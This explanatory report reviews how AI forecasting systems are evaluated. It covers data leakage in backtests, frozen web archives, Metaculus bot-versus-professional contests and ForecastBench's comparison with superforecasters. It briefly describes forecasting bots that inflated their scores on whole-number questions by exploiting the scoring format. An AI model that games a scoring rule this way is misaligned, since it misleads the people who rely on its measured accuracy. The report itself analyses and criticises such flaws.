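FutureSearch ran two different checks on Claude Opus 5, which has a cutoff of May 2026, before publishing the model's results on questions dated late April and May 2026. The model got none of five questions about events in May right, including who won the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision. Its lead over other models was also smaller on questions that resolved within days of the cutoff than on those that resolved six weeks later. If it had memorized outcomes, its lead would have been larger on the earlier questions. The second check is more informative because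 a model may be influenced by facts it can't state when asked. FutureSearch concedes that fresher background knowledge may still have helped the model, which would be another case of context bias.

### Search results from after the forecast date

Most AI forecasters search the web, so even a model that knows nothing about an outcome may find it there. Many testers have relied on the search engine's date filter to prevent this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how well the filter works. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, had a language model write 10 to 20 searches for each, and used the filter to limit results to pages from before the question opened. This produced about 100 pages per question from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo. Another model rated each page from 0 (no relevant later information)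 to 4 (the page directly reveals the answer).

| Questions with at least one page that contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Major leakage (a rating of 3 or 4) | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself (a rating of 4) | 41% | 55% |

About a third of all the pages contained information from after the cutoff. Two people checked 134 of the model's ratings and agreed exactly with 76% of them, and most disagreements were only one step apart.

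Some of the pages had changed since publication. For a question from November 2021 on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a database from 2017 that its owners had kept updating through 2023. Other pages were old but had new material around them, such as a 2016 article with a link to news of a launch in December 2023. Some carried the wrong date, such as one marked as last updated in 2020 that reported Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an outcome by omission. For a question on whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 listed no war.

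To measure how leakage affects scores, El Lahib and colleagues used 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page containing the answer. The model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.242 when it read only pages without later information, about the same as with no pages (0.244). It scored 0.108 when it read only pages with major leakage.

The difference shows how much leaked pages can inflate a score, but the effect is probably smaller in typical backtests. The researchers chose questions whose answers were available and removed the clean pages that would normally appear alongside them. AI forecasters also often read far fewer than 100 pages. The system of Halawi and colleagues used 15 summaries, although a filter for the most relevant articles may well favour one that reports the outcome. Leakage was also more common for older questions. Of the pages Google returned, 46% contained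 later information for questions from 2021 and 2022, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

The order of search results can leak later information even when the pages themselves are old. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan", limiting results to before December 2018, and the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. The pages might all have been authentic, but their ranking probably reflected the later pandemic. A forecaster that searched for the risks facing China in 2020 could pick up a similar hint about what happened.

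Some testers, including Alur and colleagues, use a language model to find pages that leak the outcome. Paleka and colleagues explain that discarding those pages introduces another bias. An article that now reports the outcome may originally have pointed the other way, so discarding it removes misleading evidence that a forecaster working at the time would have had to deal with. A filter that knows the answer can distort the evidence further. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a system with such a filter. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) report in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that this filter withheld a legitimate prediction of award nominations because the prediction turned out to be right.

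Wang and colleagues instead have a model judge when each page's text became public, without seeing the question or the answer. The filter withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When they rechecked 3,087 pages with a more careful setting, they found 14 that it should not have let through. Even at this low rate, a forecaster that reads 20 pages for each of several hundred questions would probably read a few such pages.

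### Questions that give away their answers

The choice of questions can reveal outcomes even to a forecaster with no access to the web. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question written in 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" A forecaster given this question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is No, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a Yes could not yet be known. Likewise, a question on whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can appear among resolved questions in 2024 only if the war has already begun. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions used by Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10% in another dataset, had answers that could be inferred this way. Testers can prevent this by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed any of the possible answers by the time of the test.

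Questions that researchers write afterwards from news articles have a worse problem, because news mostly reports things that happened. One such dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question suggests the answer is Yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions of this kind and gave it no news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it was right only 55% and 59% of the time. A high score on questions written from news articles may therefore show little about forecasting ability.

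Wang and colleagues reduce this bias by looking for events that were still pending on the forecast date. For regular publications such as GDP figures, they find the scheduled date in an old calendar and set the threshold with a fixed rule that uses only earlier figures, so the wording can't depend on the result. One question is whether UK growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter.

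### Tuning on the test period

Developers can also leak information when they use past questions to improve a system. Suppose they train a model on 2024 questions in random order. If a question about who won the US presidential election comes before one about the party primaries, its answer reveals one of the primary winners. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but then the model has always just been trained on the latest events, so it is trained to predict only a short way ahead.

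The same problem affects the final score if the training and test questions come from the same months, because different questions can still depend on the same election or war. Developers who only adjust prompts face a milder version of this problem. If few ceasefires held in the test period, a prompt that encourages scepticism about ceasefires will score well but may do badly the following year. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods with different forecast dates, so that no single event can influence all the results.

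### Frozen web archives

To avoid leakage through search, FutureSearch's software looks for everything relevant on the web when it creates a question and stores copies of the pages. Months later, AI forecasters can search those copies but not the live web. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first set of questions built this way and reported that the results were comparable to those from live forecasts on open questions. The second edition, described in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), has 1,417 questions from October 2025, with an average of about 10,100 stored pages each. The third has 2,386 questions.

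A frozen archive lets testers compare models on the same questions and evidence, even if the models came out months apart. Liptay and colleagues gave two versions of Google's Gemini the same research notes for all 1,417 questions. The newer version scored 0.129 and the older one 0.138. In a live test, both models would have had to answer before the outcomes were known.

The archive does not remove every leak. FutureSearch's search tool, RetroSearch, sends each query to today's Google and then drops any page without a stored copy. The Wuhan problem remains because Google's current ranking still affects which old pages the forecaster sees. Wang and colleagues avoid this by ranking pages using only the contents of their archive, which holds about 20 million news pages and 684 old versions of Wikipedia articles. *FutureSim* (2026) also uses a local archive, of 7.36 million news articles, because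 its developers found faults in search services' date filters.

An archive may also lack pages that a forecaster would have found on the live web, which would make the forecaster look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues tested for this with eight models and 287 questions dated July 1, 2026. They report scores on the Brier Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Higher scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 50. GPT-6 Astra scored 54.3 without search, 57.6 with the archive and 58.4 with both the archive and screened web pages. On average, the archive alone provided about four-fifths of the improvement from using both. It did less well on technology, health and culture, probably because the decisive facts were often on company or regulators' websites. These results also show that search can help without any leaked pages, although the clean pages in El Lahib and colleagues' test gave no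 benefit.

Freezing the web doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so questions become unsuitable for testing models trained on later information. Liptay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7, which has a cutoff of January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after the question date on their October 2025 questions. FutureSearch has to collect a new archive before each new set of questions resolves. Wang and colleagues can build a set for any past date that their news archive covers, but to test a new model they still have to wait until enough events have happened after its cutoff.

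It is also easier to tune a forecaster to a test that can be rerun. Liptay and colleagues used the second edition to develop a forecaster that beat the best single model on that edition by 0.011. On the third edition's new questions, FutureSearch's system still led the best single model, but by 0.005. This rival model was newer, so the smaller lead doesn't show that the earlier lead came from tuning.

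### Prospective tests and their limits

In a prospective test, the tester records forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests work this way. If the tester enforces the deadline, no outcome can leak through training data, search results or the choice of questions. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports a comparison on ForecastBench questions that excluded late forecasts, because the systems could have looked up the results.

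The disadvantage of a prospective test is that developers must wait for the outcomes before they can score the forecasts. According to FutureSearch, this wait pushes them to release whatever looked good during development and check its leaderboard results later. They also can't repeat the test with a different prompt once the outcomes are known, and a model released next year will have to answer different questions. A backtest on a frozen archive is therefore better for choosing between two versions of a system. A prospective test is much stronger evidence of how accurate the chosen system is, and Paleka and colleagues recommend live evaluation for final claims.

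Their second argument, which applies to both kinds of test, is that even a score free of leakage may not carry over to real forecasting. Many test questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and their topics reflect what users of those sites enjoy predicting. Polymarket has many questions on cryptocurrency prices and sports, and some ForecastBench questions follow fixed templates, such as whether a French weather station will record a higher temperature than on the day of the forecast. Success on such questions is weak evidence that a system can forecast a coup or the result of a drug trial. A system may also just copy the human crowd, so Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the system improves on it.

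A leaderboard can also reward gambling when many questions depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with repeated flips of a biased coin that lands on its favoured side two-thirds of the time. That side is equally likely to be heads or tails, so before the first flip, the honest forecast for every flip is 50%, which gives a log score of 0.69 (lower is better). A forecaster that always says 67% for heads will average 0.64 if the coin favours heads and 0.87 if it favours tails. Gambling gives a worse score on average, but in a long series the honest forecaster will almost certainly lose to whichever gambler guessed the right side. Similarly, a system that treated the 2024 election as already decided could have topped a benchmark full of questions about US politics in 2025 if it had guessed the winner correctly.

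Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they have not proved that fixing these flaws would lower the published scores. Flaws that help every system equally might not change the rankings. But a user usually needs to know how accurate a forecaster will be on a particular kind of question, and a ranking doesn't provide that. FutureSearch warns that its benchmark questions concern world events and resolve within months, while its product for investors forecasts company revenues and profit margins five or more years ahead.

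## Live contests between AI forecasters and professionals

Metaculus has run prospective tests of AI forecasters against its Pro Forecasters since the third quarter of 2024. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes the project's three parts: a leaderboard of AI models that all receive the same prompt, tournaments for bots (AI forecasters that developers build and run themselves), and human forecasts for comparison. The main tournament runs every four months and has a $50,000 prize fund.

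### How a season works

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the Spring 2026 season, which ran from January 7 to April 15. In it, 173 bots competed, 111 from outside developers and the rest from Metaculus. Seven of the ten most successful developers were hobbyists. The bots answered 297 questions that counted, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Just over half were yes-or-no, and the others asked for a number or a choice among several options. A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed 90 minutes later.

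Ten Pros answered 99 of these questions, which Metaculus drew at random from each week's list. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of those three days and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

The bots and the Pros competed under unequal conditions. The Pros had more time and could learn from their colleagues, while the bots always worked from the latest news, which a Pro could take into account only by returning to a question. The Pros also use language models, as Metaculus (2026) points out in a synthesis of its research up to May, so the contest doesn't compare AI with unaided people.

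### The peer score

FutureEval ranks forecasters by the peer score, which compares each one with the others who answered the same question. It takes the probability p that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and the geometric mean g of the probabilities that the others gave to it (the geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product). The score is

100 × ln(p / g)

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.8 to an event that happens, and the geometric mean of the others' forecasts is 0.6. The forecaster earns 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29 points. If every other forecaster had said 0.6 and the event had not happened, the score would be 100 × ln(0.2/0.4), a loss of 69 points. If such events happen 80% of the time, the forecaster still gains about 9 points per question on average.

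Forecasters are scored relative to one another, so a hard question doesn't count against anyone, but the same forecasts earn more points against weaker opponents. The combined forecast of Metaculus' users averages 14.8 against those users. GreeneiBot2, the bot that won in Spring 2026, averaged 18.9 against other bots. Because the opponents were different, its higher score doesn't show that it forecasts better than Metaculus' users combined.

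Metaculus compares the bots with the Pros by combining each side into a team, using the median forecast for yes-or-no questions. It then calculates the same score with the bot team's probability as p and the Pro team's as g. A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave 60% to what happened, the bots typically gave about 49%.

### The results of six seasons

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% range |
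|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last range is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson gives for Summer 2026. The Pros won clearly in three of the first four seasons, and the bots showed no sign of catching up. The result for the second quarter of 2025 was the bots' worst yet when Metaculus published it. Most of the gap closed between the middle of 2025 and early 2026, when developers also had much better models. The series has no score for Fall 2025, so the change can't be dated more precisely.

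A p-value of 0.935 means that if the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points, in either direction, in 93.5% of such contests. It is not the probability that the teams are equally good. The range is more informative, because it shows which gaps are compatible with the Summer results. These include a bot lead of about six points and a Pro lead of six and a half, which is like the Pros giving 60% to an outcome that happens when the bots give it 56%. They don't include the 20-point lead the Pros had a year earlier.

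The Summer score is closer to zero than the Spring score, but it is weaker evidence that the teams are equally good because its range is wider. If a tester had decided in advance that a lead under five points was too small to matter, only the Spring result would justify calling the teams equivalent. Combining the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a Pro lead of about one point, with a range from a four-point Pro lead to a two-point bot lead. Reliably detecting a true one-point lead would take about 2,600 questions if they varied as much as those in Spring, but the Pros answer only about 100 a season.

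The average score also hides differences between questions. In Spring 2026 the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots led by 3.47 points on the 27 numeric questions, and trailed by 2.51 on the 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on the 9 multiple-choice ones. Metaculus advises against reading much into these figures because there were so few questions of each type. Still, the overall near-tie may not apply when someone wants the probability of a single event.

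Bots can also score higher on numeric questions without forecasting better. Forecasters have to spread probability over all the possible values, which people do by adjusting a curve on a screen. Some developers noticed that when the answer had to be a whole number, their bots could raise their scores by putting all the probability on whole numbers and none in between. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it finds them.

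### How Metaculus picks the ten best bots

Metaculus ranks the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer, of which 198 counted in Spring 2026, and the ten bots with the highest total scores form the team. Metaculus then scores the match only on the questions that both the bots and the Pros answered. If it also used those shared questions to choose the team, the team would include some bots that had been lucky on them.

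This changed who was on the team. The fourth-best bot on the shared questions, cassi, didn't make it, while four bots on the team finished outside the top 20 when Metaculus ranked bots and Pros together on those questions.

The method may still slightly overstate the bots' skill. Both sets of questions come from the same months, so a bot that happened to take the right view of a war or the economy could benefit on both. Metaculus also chooses the Pros before the season starts, based on their past records, but identifies the ten best bots only from that season's results. Anyone who needed a forecast in January 2026 would have had to guess which of the 173 bots would turn out best. The team's score is a fair estimate of what the strongest bots can do together, but a user who picks a bot from last season's leaderboard should expect somewhat less accurate forecasts.

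A poor choice of bots can badly hurt a team's score. In Spring 2026 the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In Summer 2026 a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, according to Wilson. Metaculus had found the opposite with people, where everyone's combined forecast beat that of the best few. Large bot teams probably do worse because many of the weaker bots make the same mistakes.

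### Why individual Pros still rank higher

In Spring 2026 nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot, and the tenth finished behind two bots. By Summer the Pros' advantage had shrunk, but they still took the top four places and six of the top ten. The bots almost matched the Pros as a team, even though they did much worse individually.

The Pros' discussions probably explain part of this. Each Pro could see the other nine forecasts before settling on a number, so an individual Pro's score already reflects some benefit from teamwork, and taking the median adds less. The bots worked separately, which left more errors for the median to cancel. Comparing one bot with one expert working alone would require a test in which the experts couldn't see one another's answers.

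Participation also affects the individual ranking, because Metaculus ranks by total score. The bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points in Spring 2026, which would have put it fifth, but it answered only 71 of the 99 shared questions and came 15th. Adding up scores stops a bot from winning with a few lucky answers, but a technical fault can then look like poor judgement. The developer of nostreambot, the best bot with public code, estimated that it lost about 150 points by missing ten questions and another 80 by confusing the units on a single question.

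Simple bots have fallen behind more elaborate ones. Metaculus' own bots mostly search for news, use a prompt of about 30 lines and combine five forecasts. One came first in the first quarter of 2025 and another came second in the next quarter, but the best one came 18th in Spring 2026. In its May synthesis, Metaculus put the best model on its leaderboard about 16 peer points behind the Pros, and projected that simple bots would overtake the Pros around June 2027. So the bot team's near-tie doesn't show that a good model with a short prompt can forecast as well as the Pros.

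### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and bots. According to Astral Codex Ten, it has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal and whether the United States will attack Iran. In the Spring 2026 Cup, people came first and second, and an AI forecaster from the company Preseen came third. In late August, de Neufville reported that a bot called laertes was leading the Summer Cup and that AI forecasters held five of the top ten places. When the Cup ended in September, AI systems had taken the first two places. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that no AI had won it before.

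In the same summer, four Pros beat every bot in FutureEval, while two AI systems beat every person in the Cup. Both results can be right because the contests reward different things.

FutureEval and the Cup differ in how much they reward updating. FutureEval gives bots 90 minutes per question and scores only the forecasts that stand when the question closes. Cup questions stay open for much longer, so forecasters who keep checking the news have an advantage. The advantage is largest under Metaculus' ordinary peer score, which averages over the whole time a question is open. Suppose a bot and a person both forecast 50% on a question that is open for ten days, and then news comes out that justifies 90%. The bot updates to 90% at once, and the person does so five days later. If the event happens, the bot earns 59 points more than the person for each of those five days, or about 29 points when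 averaged over all ten. The person's judgement was just as good, but a bot can check fifty questions every day for months, which few people will do.

Participation matters even more in the Cup than in FutureEval, because many entrants answer only a few questions. A bot that Metaculus built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 in the Spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among those, below the middle, because all 32 forecasters ahead of it were in that group. A high percentile in an open contest is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless it is calculated only among those who took part throughout.

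Luck also affects the top places in the Cup more than it affects a comparison between teams, because the Cup has few questions and many strong entrants. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares Cup results to exhibition matches. After the Spring Cup, Astral Codex Ten said people and AI were statistically tied.

Luck is unlikely to explain everything, though, because the same bots keep appearing. The bot cassi was fourth in the Cup on August 20 and had come sixth in FutureEval's Spring tournament, while manticAI was fifth in the Cup and had come fourth in the Spring. Laertes had been on the Spring bot team. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people. The Cup is good evidence that a few AI systems belong among the top entrants in an open contest, but much weaker evidence that they are more accurate than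 professionals who answer every question and share their reasoning.

### What bot makers report about their methods

After each season, Metaculus asks developers how they built their bots and compares the answers with the bots' scores. It received 39 replies for Fall 2025, 29 of them from prize winners, and 58 for Spring 2026. It based the Spring correlations on the 42 bots that had answered at least 100 questions in the main tournament. A correlation of 1 would mean that a practice and the score always rise together, and 0 would mean they are unrelated.

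| Practice | Correlation with score, Fall 2025 | Correlation with score, Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using more research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Capping very high and very low probabilities | 0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | 0.38 (winners only) | 0.02 |
| Spending more hours on development | 0.08 | 0.32 |

None of these findings held up well from one season to the next. The surveys differed, since some of the Fall figures cover only prize winners and the Spring figures use average scores instead of totals. But the Fall results are also what one would expect if the strongest correlations were partly luck. Metaculus tested 33 features in Spring. Four passed the usual 5% threshold, when chance alone would produce one or two, and none passed after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. The four features were use of GPT-5.4 for the final forecast (0.42),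 lookup of similar questions or prediction markets (0.34), direct extraction of text from web pages (0.33) and development time (0.32).

Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that a practice works. A developer who spends hundreds of hours on a bot is likely to add web scraping, buy access to the newest model and fix more errors, and the survey can't separate these effects. The figures can also be misleading. In Spring, bots that combined several forecasts did slightly worse than those that didn't (a correlation of −0.19), although experiments such as Alur and colleagues' found that combining runs helps. With only 41 bots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.12. In Fall, 86% of the winners combined forecasts, so few didn't, and the survey provides little evidence of whether combining helped.

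If looking up prediction markets helps the bots, some of their accuracy in these contests may come from human forecasters, even though the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts.

Tests that change one thing at a time are more trustworthy. In Spring Metaculus ran eight pairs of its own bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering. The bot that reasoned more won in all eight pairs. That would happen by chance once in 256 times if the pairs were independent, but they weren't fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions. For GPT-5.1, the extra reasoning raised the average score from 4.6 to 11.3. Metaculus also gave eleven bots the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements. The best two, Perplexity and AskNews, scored 3.5 and 3.2, with margins of error larger than the scores. The choice between good search services seems not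 to matter much, though search itself may well matter a great deal.

Evidence is mixed on whether adjusting bots' forecasts after they are made improves accuracy. Metaculus improved the Brier score of bots' forecasts on yes-or-no questions from the first half of 2025 by 0.016 using Platt scaling. This method uses past outcomes to fit a formula that moves all of a forecaster's probabilities towards or away from 50%. In the Spring 2026 survey, however, bots that used code to push their forecasts towards 0% or 100% tended to score worse (−0.30, just short of the 5% threshold). These findings are compatible because a fitted correction moves forecasts in whichever direction past errors suggest, while pushing every forecast outwards does harm if the bot is already confident enough. A correction fitted to 2025 bots may also be wrong for newer ones.

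Improvements that developers measure in advance can disappear in a live contest. Metaculus tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts closer to those of the human crowd, and the new prompt beat the old one in that test. But in the Fall 2025 tournament, the new prompt averaged 2.8 points per question over about 350 questions, while the old one averaged 4.7.

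## ForecastBench and the comparison with superforecasters and market prices

FutureEval gives bots and Pros the same questions, but only about 100 a season. ForecastBench collects forecasts on 500 questions every two weeks and is the only benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. But the superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024, and today's AI systems have never been given the questions from that round. Any comparison between today's systems and the superforecasters therefore depends on how the benchmark corrects for the difference in questions.

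### How a round works

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) takes 250 of each round's 500 questions from datasets on armed conflict, the economy, share prices and other subjects. A program writes these "dataset questions" from templates. One in September 2025 asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later, and another asked whether the Philippines would have more riots than its recent average. The other 250, the "market questions", come from the platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

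Entrants give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. FRI assembles the questions and records the market prices ten days before the forecasts are due. Tournament entrants receive these prices with the questions and can search the web, combine models or build any other system. A separate baseline leaderboard shows how models do without tools or prices.

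A new system joins the tournament leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts. Until then, its results appear on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. The overall score averages the dataset score and the market score equally, even though far fewer market questions have resolved. The superforecasters' 57 results on market questions therefore count as much as their 521 on dataset questions.

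### The difficulty adjustment

ForecastBench measures the difficulty of a market question by the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. It subtracts this from the forecaster's Brier score and averages the differences over the questions the forecaster answered. A negative average means the forecaster did better than the market. The benchmark then adds the market's average Brier score across the whole pool of questions, which puts the result back on the usual Brier scale.

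Suppose forecaster A answered easy questions and forecaster B answered hard ones, and the market's average Brier score across the whole pool is 0.08:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Brier score (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Market's Brier score on the same questions | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Difference from the market | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Adjusted score, after adding 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
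| Brier Index (higher is better) | 65.4 | 70.0 |

B has the worse raw score but ranks higher because it nearly matched the market on questions where the market also scored badly. A question's difficulty partly reflects how surprising the outcome was. If the price was 90% and the event didn't happen, the question gets a difficulty of 0.81, even if 90% was a sensible forecast. This matters little over hundreds of questions, but the superforecasters have only 57.

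Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' scores. It treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and another for the question, and finds the numbers that best fit all the scores. Forecasters who never answered the same questions can then be compared through others whose questions overlap with theirs. If superforecasters beat an old model by 0.03 in 2024, and a new model beats the same old model by 0.02 in 2026, the benchmark estimates that superforecasters are ahead of the new model by 0.01.

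Each link in such a chain adds error. The old model may also have become a worse forecaster by 2026 because its knowledge is out of date. Its poor scores would then make the 2026 questions look harder than they were, and the new model would get too much credit. FRI limits this problem by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

FRI tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's public data and code, reports that the adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. That is a large improvement, but no simulation can show how today's superforecasters would have answered today's questions.

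### The Brier Index

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has converted adjusted scores into the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On the index, always answering 50% earns 50, and perfect foresight earns 100. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds convert the superforecasters' overall score at the time, 0.086, to an index of 70.6. A forecaster who gave 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't would get the same score. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right, since someone who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that didn't would earn only 51.

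The post also wrongly stated that the index, like the Brier score, is strictly proper, and a reader pointed out the error. On a single question, the index is 100 minus the absolute difference between forecast and outcome in percentage points, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error and published a correction, explaining that the ranking is unaffected. Because the conversion to the index is applied after scores are averaged, it changes the size of the gaps between forecasters but not their order.

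The size of the gaps does matter for predictions about progress. FRI extended a straight trend line in Brier scores and projected that AI would match superforecasters in March 2027. The projected date moved to May 2027 when FRI applied the same method to the same data using the Brier Index.

### The July 2026 parity claim

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the best AI forecaster on the tournament leaderboard, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. By March 2026 the gap was 2.7 points on the Brier Index, or a little over a year of progress by Kučinskas and colleagues' estimate. FRI announced likely parity only four months later.

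The Forecasting Research Institute's July post reports a test of whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters' median forecast. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for a system from the company Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant, but the xAI and Google DeepMind p-values fit a modest human lead somewhat better than exact parity.

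On the dataset questions, which make up half of the benchmark, AI systems had caught up with the superforecasters by May, and by July 17 submissions ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard. FRI considers the market questions, which make up the other half, a better test of judgement because many concern one-off events for which looking up data and base rates isn't enough. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these questions too, the first AI system to do so apart from an anonymous entry.

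FRI cautions that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the statistical link to them becomes less reliable over time. It also says that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the margins of error overlap so much that parity is a better description than an AI lead.

Preliminary rankings deserve particular caution. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in mid-April, after more questions had resolved. FRI's own analysis, however, suggests that early rankings are fairly stable. Seventeen submissions are also harder to dismiss than four, although a run of questions that happened to suit AI could have improved all their scores.

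### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters to governments and companies and owns the trademark on the word, so it has a commercial interest in human forecasters staying ahead. It is also developing AI forecasting tools. Its objections still need to be answered on their merits, and FRI had already acknowledged some of them.

The most serious objection is that AI developers can submit a better system every two weeks, while the superforecasters' entry consists of forecasts from July 2024. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, quotes FRI's confirmation that the newer models and the superforecasters have no questions in common, and proposes a contest with the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules for both sides. FutureEval comes close to this, and the 0.26-point gap that Wilson reports between its bots and Metaculus'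 Pros for Summer 2026 was far from statistically significant. Hatch anticipates this comparison and points out that the Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, who work in teams. But the Pros are also proven forecasters who discuss their answers, so their near-tie with the bots makes parity with superforecasters more plausible.

Good Judgment's complaint about the lack of teamwork is part of a wider objection that the study by Karger and colleagues was a poor test of what superforecasters can do. The study's discussion stage partly answers the complaint about teamwork, but about eight people answered each question, under time pressure. Even a basic job for a client involves at least 16, with people assigned to challenge the forecast and chances to update it. Such a team would probably have done better, but nobody knows by how much. The benchmark therefore compares AI with superforecasters'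 performance in a brief exercise, so a client choosing between an AI system and Good Judgment's full service would need a different comparison.

Another objection is that developers now know the templates and data sources behind the dataset questions and can build a system to suit them, whereas the superforecasters were seeing the questions for the first time in 2024. Good Judgment calls the developers' situation an open-book exam. For example, a developer could write a program that calculates how often a French temperature reading rises over a week, which would raise the score without improving forecasts on other subjects.

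Good Judgment argues that some of the market questions have the same problem. FRI's July post gives two examples: whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment points out that sports and climate databases provide much of the answer to both. It would prefer questions from real decision-makers, including some that ask for a number or a choice among several outcomes, formats that ForecastBench doesn't yet offer.

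FRI's closest thing to a reply is its list of plans for autumn 2026, which includes a new round with superforecasters, updated dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values. These would directly address the frozen sample and the familiar templates. Good Judgment expects a new round to "reset the clock" if FRI runs it like the last one, since the human forecasts would immediately start to age again. As of early December 2026, FRI does not appear to have published results from the new round. Alexander reviewed AI forecasting on November 19, after talking to people at FRI, and still cited the July post as the ForecastBench evidence.

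Good Judgment's own evidence comes from a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024. An AI system did as well as the market but no better, and its explanations referred to market prices as a starting point. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, at which the Fed cut rates, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was below 90%. This is weak evidence, because the Fed makes only about eight such decisions a year, and moving from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score by less than 0.01. But it is unclear how much of the AI system's accuracy came from the market, and the same uncertainty applies to every market question on ForecastBench.

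### What copying the price would score

FRI noticed in October 2025 that GPT-4.5 was the best AI model on market questions, even though several newer models had entered. It had scored well by largely copying the prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. Copying a good price gives good scores, but it gives the user only what the market's website already shows for free. The forecaster also repeats any error in the price, including errors caused by market manipulation.

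The 2024 results already showed that seeing the price helped models. All the top models in Karger and colleagues' study had seen the crowd's forecasts. The best of them scored 0.122, compared with 0.136 for the best model that hadn't.

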